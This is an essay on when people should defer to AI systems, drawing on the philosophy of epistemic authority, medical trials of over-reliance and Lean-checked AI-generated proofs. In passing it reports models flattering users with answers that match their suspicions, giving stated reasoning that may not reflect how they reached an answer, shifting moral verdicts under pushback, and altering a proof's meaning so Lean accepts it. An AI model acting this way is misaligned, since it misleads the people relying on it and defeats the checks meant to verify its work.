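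Majszak and Sartori suggest that AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. People check instruments by testing them against known samples, and they check experts by examining their qualifications and questioning them. A hospital can check a language model in both ways. It can run the model on thousands of old cases in which the correct diagnosis is known, which it could never do with a newly hired doctor, and then ask the model to defend a particular answer. In this respect, the evidence about a machine can be better than the evidence about a human expert. The tests are informative only if the old cases resemble the new ones and were not in the model's training data.

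### How much of the dispute is about a word

Chalmers proposes testing whether a dispute is verbal by dropping the disputed word and seeing what the two sides still disagree about. Suppose the patient knows that a model gives the right diagnosis in 95% of cases like hers. Hauswald would call the model an authority, and Ferrario and colleagues would grant it weak authority at most. Bell would not call it an authority but would reason about it much as if it were one. All of them could agree, without using the word "authority", that she has a strong reason to believe her thyroid is underactive. To that extent their disagreement is verbal, and it shouldn't affect her confidence in the diagnosis.

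Mizrahi's concern about indifference passes the test. If it is a reason to doubt that a model's record extends to questions nobody has checked, it should lower a user's confidence in the model's answers to those questions, whatever we call the model. The accountability objection passes for a different reason, because it concerns whom the patient can question or blame if the diagnosis is wrong, and perhaps whether anyone had a motive to get it right.

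Another disagreement is about whether people are obliged to rely on an AI system because it is highly accurate. Ferrario and colleagues oppose the view that they are. But such an obligation need not depend on the system being an authority. A doctor who ignores a reliable blood test is at fault for disregarding good evidence, even though nobody thinks the analyser is an authority. If a model's diagnoses became as dependable as the blood test, a doctor who ignored them would be open to the same criticism, whether or not the model was called an authority.

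*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a tension, which also arises with human sources, between using evidence to identify an authority and believing things on its authority. A patient who believes a diagnosis because she has studied the model's record is still relying on her own assessment of the evidence, while one who believes it simply because the model gave it has stopped assessing the evidence. They hold the same belief but may act differently after a new test result, since only the first is in the habit of asking what evidence supports the diagnosis.

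Calling a model an authority could also make some users less careful. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites a 2022 study by Kapania and colleagues, who found that users in India often treated AI judgments as correct and safe whatever the stakes. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* allows that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task if its user sufficiently understands what it does and what it can't do. Someone who has a model organise documents, for instance, should know that it doesn't verify their claims or guarantee that nothing is missing. A clinic that offered patients a diagnostic model would help them understand it better by telling them which conditions it often misses than by telling them whether it is an authority.

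## How much weight an AI's answer should carry

Suppose a language model with an excellent record on such cases gives a different diagnosis to the patient who suspected anaemia because she was pale. She has a strong reason to believe the model, whether or not it counts as an authority, but she still has to decide what to do with her own reasons for suspecting anaemia. On the preemption view, which Zagzebski defends, an authority's verdict replaces those reasons, while on the total evidence view she weighs the verdict together with them.

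### The track-record argument and its critics

The main argument for preemption comes from Raz. If an authority is right more often than I am, I do best by always adopting its view. In a passage Jäger quotes, Raz writes that when he does this, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". If I sometimes keep my own view, I will occasionally avoid one of the authority's mistakes, but more often make a mistake that the authority would have avoided.

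This assumes that I can't tell which of the authority's views are mistaken. Jäger describes an episode from when the philosopher Bocheński was training as a pilot. Bocheński had carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed. But he may have had good reasons for the higher altitude that the instructor didn't know. If he had just heard a storm warning for the lower route, for example, he would have been foolish to ignore it.

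Constantin and Grundmann defend preemption by arguing that authorities have normally considered a layperson's reasons already. They make an exception when the layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight and a layperson sees no comet in a clear sky, the layperson may trust her eyes, because the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain. Jäger replies that the layperson's eyes are just as good when she does see the comet, so the astronomer would lose authority on the question even when the prediction is correct.

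Preemption also has odd results when the authority and the layperson agree. Suppose the patient had suspected her thyroid from the start because her skin was dry. Preemption requires her to stop counting her dry skin as a reason and base her belief only on the model's verdict. Katherine Dormandy argues that the two reasons together make the diagnosis more probable than the verdict does alone. Keeping both reasons also makes the patient's belief more stable, because she still has her dry skin as evidence if she later discovers that the model was unreliable.

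Preemptionists object that this counts the same evidence twice, because the authority probably relied on the dry skin too. Jäger doubts that the objection works, since learning that an authority also finds a reason convincing differs from having that reason. But the objection has some force, because if the model's verdict already fully reflects the patient's dry skin, she shouldn't become more confident by counting it again. How much her own reasons should count depends on how much of her evidence the authority has already used.

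Jennifer Lackey's objection concerns people whose community has taught them to trust the wrong sources. Someone raised among extremists may conscientiously judge that the group's leaders are more likely to be right than she is. If she lets their views replace her own reasons, she loses the doubts that might have led her to leave. Jäger points out that the leaders are not better placed than she is, so on his definition they were never authorities. This defends his definition, but from her position she can't tell that the rule of replacing her own reasons with an authority's views doesn't apply to her.

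Sarah Wright argues that preemption commits authorities to treating their own belief as a reason that replaces everyone else's, which would make them closed-minded. A model that treated its own diagnosis this way would ignore a repeat blood test that came back normal. However, preemptionists need not accept this, because a patient defers to an authority that is better placed than she is, and an authority can't be better placed than itself.

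Some critics of preemption, including Lackey, think it is never the right response. Others, including Jäger, think it can be right when a person knows nothing about the question and the authority is known to be highly reliable. The patient is in roughly that position when she asks whether calcium interferes with levothyroxine.

### A worked example

Suppose a user and an AI system both answer 100 yes/no questions. The AI gets 90 right and the user gets 70 right. Their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the user is right or wrong.

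| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User right** | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| **User wrong** | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those. If the user always adopts the AI's answer, she scores 90. If she overrides it on *n* of the disagreements and is right on *k* of these, her score is:

90 + *k* − (*n* − *k*) = 90 + 2*k* − *n*

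Overriding the AI therefore raises her score only if she is right in more than half of the cases she picks. If she picks 17 of the 34 at random, she will be right in about 3.5 of them on average, and her score will fall to 80. If she overrides only eight answers that she has special reason to doubt, and is right in five of those cases, she scores 92. Raz's argument is therefore correct only for users who can't pick out the AI's mistakes.

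The user needs to know how confident to be as well as which answer to choose. When she and the AI agree, their answer is right in 63 of 66 cases, or about 95%. When they disagree, the AI is right in 27 of 34, or about 79%. A user who preempts ignores this difference and is 90% confident every time. She gives the same answers as a user who weighs all the evidence, and her confidence is correct on average, but it is too low when she and the AI agree and too high when they disagree. The average squared gap between her confidence and the truth is 0.090, compared with 0.084 for the user who weighs everything.

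The gap is small, but it can affect what the user should do. If a treatment is worth starting only when the diagnosis is at least 85% likely, a user who preempts will start it every time, while a user who weighs the evidence will first get another test whenever she and the AI disagree.

Her own reasons can also be much stronger on some questions than on others. Suppose that on one question she has the kind of evidence that makes her right 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. The AI's 90% is odds of 9 to 1. If the AI disagrees with her, the combined odds are 19 to 9 in her favour, so she should keep her answer with about 68% confidence. This works only if she really is right 95% of the time when she has such evidence, and people often overestimate how often they are right.

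The results change if the AI has already used her evidence. In the extreme case, her answer is a less careful reading of facts the AI has already taken into account, so it adds nothing to the AI's. If she is still right 70% of the time, they must agree on 75 of the 100 questions and disagree on 25, and the AI is right 90% of the time in both groups. She should therefore be 90% confident in the AI's answer whether or not she agrees with it, as preemption recommends, and the extra support Dormandy describes disappears.

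Real cases usually fall in between. The patient typed her symptoms and test results into the model, so her pallor should not count again. But suppose she didn't mention that she was recovering from a serious illness when the nurse took her blood. Recovering from a serious illness can temporarily raise the hormone level, so this is new evidence. She can give it to the model and ask again, preferably in a new conversation, instead of weighing it herself.

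### Lange's rule for deferring to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the debate to what he calls artificial epistemic authorities, AI systems that serve as epistemic authorities for their users. He finds the AI version of preemption, which he calls AI Preemptionism, appealing because such systems can be extremely accurate and don't get tired. But he thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger when applied to AI.

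One reason is that a system's success may lead users to think it infallible and assume it has already considered everything they know. Another is that AI systems can shape what people see and read without showing signs of trouble, such as hesitation or incoherence. This lack of warning would make misplaced trust of the kind Lackey describes harder to correct. Lange also argues that many systems give a verdict without reasons. A doctor who gives up her own reasoning for such a verdict has no other reasoning to rely on.

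These points apply more to a program that labels scans than to current language models, which explain their answers and sometimes express doubt. They still apply to language models in part, because a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer, and models often sound sure when they are wrong.

Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the AI's output is a contributory reason that the user combines with her own. He turns this into a rule. The user should withhold or revisit her deference if any of four conditions holds:

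- **Domain mismatch:** The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- **Undermined reliability:** There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

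Otherwise, she defers.

This rule is very close to a preemption rule with exceptions. When none of the conditions holds, the user's own reasons don't count toward what to believe. Preemptionists can accept most of the exceptions. They hold that an authority's verdict preempts only within its domain, and they don't tell patients to obey a doctor who recommends 4,000 pills a day. When two equally good authorities disagree, they need some way to choose between them, as everyone does. Even the condition about novel evidence fits Constantin and Grundmann's defence, which relies on the authority having already considered the layperson's reasons.

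The real difference is in Lange's definition rather than his rule. If the AI's output is only one reason among others, the user in the example should be 95% confident when she and the AI agree and 79% when they don't. The rule doesn't cover confidence or cases of agreement. It is also unclear how the rule applies to the 34 disagreements. Because the user's errors are independent of the AI's, she probably has reasons that the AI didn't consider, so the condition about novel evidence may apply to all of them. If she then withholds deference and leaves those questions unanswered, she avoids 7 wrong answers but gives up 27 right ones. She would do much better to revisit her deference, which could mean keeping the AI's answer with less confidence.

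A user can therefore often choose answers as a preemptionist would, while setting her confidence as the total evidence view recommends. This also suggests a reply to Jarczewski (2025), who asks in *Making sense of epistemic authority* what duties people have towards better-placed sources if preemption is false. The user need not forget her own reasons, but unless she has unusually good evidence on the question, it would be a mistake to stay confident in her own answer after the AI gives a different one.

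Lange claims that his account also helps professionals keep their skills, because they have to stay alert to the four conditions. That benefit is uncertain, because a doctor who defers to the AI in every ordinary case gets little practice with such cases, and she may need that practice to recognise an unusual one. She would keep more of her skill by making her own diagnosis before looking at the AI's, which would also make her errors more independent of the AI's errors.

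The rule is also demanding, because users have to know which domain a system has been validated in and whether it has a history of bias. Lange accepts that few current systems meet the standard, and cites clinically tested programs for reading medical images as examples that come close.

### Choosing which system to rely on

A layperson can apply Goldman's tests of track record, agreement and bias to AI systems, with some changes.

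To check a system's track record, a user can ask it questions on the subject that matters to her whose answers she already knows or can look up. A few questions are enough to expose a bad system. A system that is right only 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right, so ten correct answers are decent evidence that a system is better than that. But it takes several hundred questions to tell a system that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 98% of the time. For that comparison she has to rely on published tests, and she should check that they covered the version she is using.

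A good record on a subject doesn't guarantee a good answer to a particular question. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* says that expertise covers a field, while authority on one question depends on whether the expert's belief about that question is well founded. An excellent endocrinologist may have a poorly supported view about one rare drug interaction. A patient can ask a model for the sources behind its answer and open them. Jäger also lists checks from Grundmann that require no knowledge of the field: whether the source has made a logical mistake, whether its claim conflicts with what is known in other fields, and whether other authorities disagree.

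A layperson can look for bias by asking who gains from an answer. A company that sells supplements, for example, might run the chatbot that recommends them. Language models may also be biased towards answers that please the user. A layperson can test for this by asking the same question in two new conversations, saying in one that she suspects anaemia and in the other that she suspects a thyroid problem. If the diagnosis matches her suspicion each time, she learns very little about her health from it.

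Agreement between systems is the hardest of Goldman's tests to interpret. If two models are each right on 90% of yes/no questions, their agreement is stronger evidence the less often they are wrong on the same questions.

| How the two models' errors are related | Both wrong | They agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 82% | 98.8% |
| Half of each model's errors are shared | 5% | 90% | 94.4% |
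| All errors are shared | 10% | 100% | 90% |

Consulting a second AI model adds nothing if it shares all the first model's errors. Models trained on much of the same text are likely to share some errors, and two copies of the same model are likely to share even more. A user who wants a second opinion therefore gains more from a source that could fail in a different way, such as a pharmacist, the leaflet in the medicine packet or another blood test.

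### Over-reliance and under-reliance in trials

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Trials have found both problems. In the worked example, a user who always defers to the AI accepts 7 wrong answers to questions she would have got right alone, while a user who ignores the AI misses 27 right answers.

In a trial that Selin Everett and colleagues reported in 2025, 70 clinicians worked through written cases. Those using conventional resources scored 75% on average. Those working with an AI system scored 85% if it gave its opinion first and 82% if they gave theirs first, while the system alone scored 90%. The AI therefore helped the clinicians substantially, but the trial gives no sign that the clinicians improved the AI's answers. Nor does it establish that they made the answers worse, because their scores with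 AI were not significantly different from the system's own.

In a trial first reported in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. When language models were given the full descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Some users failed to communicate important details to the model, and some relied on it too little, not taking up correct suggestions it had made. A model's accuracy on complete descriptions can therefore badly overstate how much it will help someone who doesn't know which details matter.

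In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested over-reliance on AI with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use it. Each doctor diagnosed six cases with optional advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice, so their training did not fully protect them from bad advice.

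The models in these trials are now well behind the best ones, and newer models may be better at asking users for missing details. More accurate models would also be safer to defer to on average. But over-reliance on them might be harder to reduce, because a doctor who rarely sees an error has little reason to look for one.

### When a machine can check the answer

On some questions, a user can avoid most of these difficulties by having the answer checked. Mathematics has the best examples. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a program that does this checking. Until recently, people had to translate proofs into Lean's language by hand, but AI systems can now write formal proofs themselves.

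In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether any setting of *n* on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2*ⁿ* steps. The hypothesis held that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, meaning that there is some number *c* greater than 0 such that every algorithm needs at least 2*ᶜⁿ* steps.

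Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes OpenAI's result. Leaving aside a factor that matters little for large problems, the new algorithm's running time is:

2^*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))

The *O* hides a constant factor, so dividing the exponent by *n* leaves a constant times log log *n* / √(log *n*), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The exponent therefore eventually falls below *cn*, whatever *c* is, and the hypothesis is false. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower version, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. That version also refutes the hypothesis, because its exponent divided by *n* still shrinks to zero.

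Fortnow wrote two days after the announcement that he hadn't verified the proof himself, but that it was "safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast". A reader who relies on the Lean proof is trusting the check rather than the model's authority, so they don't need to know whether the model has beliefs, cares about the truth or usually gets mathematics right. A proof that passed the same check would be just as good if it came from a model that was wrong 99% of the time.

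It doesn't remove the need for trust altogether. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends asking about such a proof:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it rely on a bug in the core of Lean?

Lean checks only what is in the file, so it matters whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a short formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. That misstatement can't be proved, but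 others are true and provable even though they aren't what the author meant. Of 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code might assume so.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider read OpenAI's Lean statement about the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that it correctly expresses the intended result for the slower version. The formal proofs also used a different kind of computer from the more ordinary one in the papers. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) says an independent researcher reported on 6 November that he had closed this gap for both companies' proofs. The article also quotes Anthropic's explanation that AI models compared its Lean proof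 with the printed one, and that other instances of the models that wrote the proof reviewed it. Such a review is useful, but copies of a model may share its blind spots. Lean's check of the formal proof doesn't have this weakness, because Lean isn't a copy of the model.

Anthropic kept the file containing its formal statement short so that people could read it. An expert who could never check the whole proof can still check a short statement. Some statements can't be kept this short, though. Xena reports that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Running the check can also be beyond most readers. Buzzard needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so readers without such a machine have to trust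 him or someone else who has compiled it.

A checked theorem also doesn't guarantee that the argument in the accompanying paper is sound. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the proof's meaning to get it accepted. They find that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to its written one. Readers can ignore this mismatch if they only want to know whether the formal theorem is true, but not if they want to learn from the paper why it is true.

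Mathematicians relied on trust long before AI. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls giving up on fully understanding several famous proofs and trusting the authors and other readers instead. A Lean proof requires less trust than that. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali also posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, and Cook reports another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Readers have a better chance of following these proofs themselves.

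Nobody can check the patient's diagnosis this way, because "this woman's thyroid is underactive" can't be derived from axioms in Lean. But one test is still often enough to check a suggested diagnosis, even though working out which illness fits a set of symptoms takes years of training. When a check is easy and doesn't depend on the model, its result can matter more than the model's track record.

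### Understanding and moral questions

People can know that something is true without understanding why. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Torres, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but it may take them years to extract an explanation from the code.

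Preemption is a poor guide when understanding is the goal. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger contrasts Zagzebski's "Hobbesian" approach, in which people replace their own reasons with the authority's view, with a "Socratic" one. A Socratic authority helps people see how strong their own reasons are and how they fit together. A good teacher wants a pupil who has made a mistake in algebra to find the step that went wrong, rather than just copy the right answer. He can't find the mistake if he has set his own reasoning aside.

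A language model can give someone an answer or help her understand the subject. If a medical student wants to learn endocrinology, she should work out a diagnosis first and then ask the model to criticise her reasoning. If she only asks for the diagnosis, she will be right more often today but may learn little. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) fears that reliable answers could remove people's incentive to understand anything, on a large scale. The argument is theoretical and doesn't measure any such decline. Hila also limits the duty to understand to a person's own areas of competence, which seems right. The student needs to understand thyroid disease because she will have to treat it, while a patient can reasonably spend her time on something else.

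Moral questions are harder to leave to an AI than factual ones. Suppose the patient learns that thyroid disease runs in families and wonders whether she ought to tell her sister, who has asked her never to make contact again. She can ask a model how likely her sister is to be affected and whether the disease is dangerous if untreated, and weigh the answers as she would any other factual claims. But whether she should respect her sister's wishes is a moral question.

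The track-record argument is hard to apply to morality. Researchers can count how many diagnoses a model gets right, but there is no agreed list of correct answers to hard moral questions. Some models also change their moral verdicts when users disagree, which is a further reason for caution. Deferring to a model would still be a problem even if its moral record were excellent. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that people should aim to understand why an action is right, and not just know that it is, because acting well involves acting for the right reasons. If the patient writes to her sister only because a model recommended it, she may do the right thing without understanding why it is right, and she couldn't explain the reason to her sister.

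This doesn't rule out all moral deference. If the patient knows that an old quarrel distorts her judgment about her sister, a fairer outside view deserves extra weight, as a wise friend's would. But she can also use a model's answer without adopting it. She can ask for the best case on each side, look for considerations she has missed, and decide which she finds convincing.
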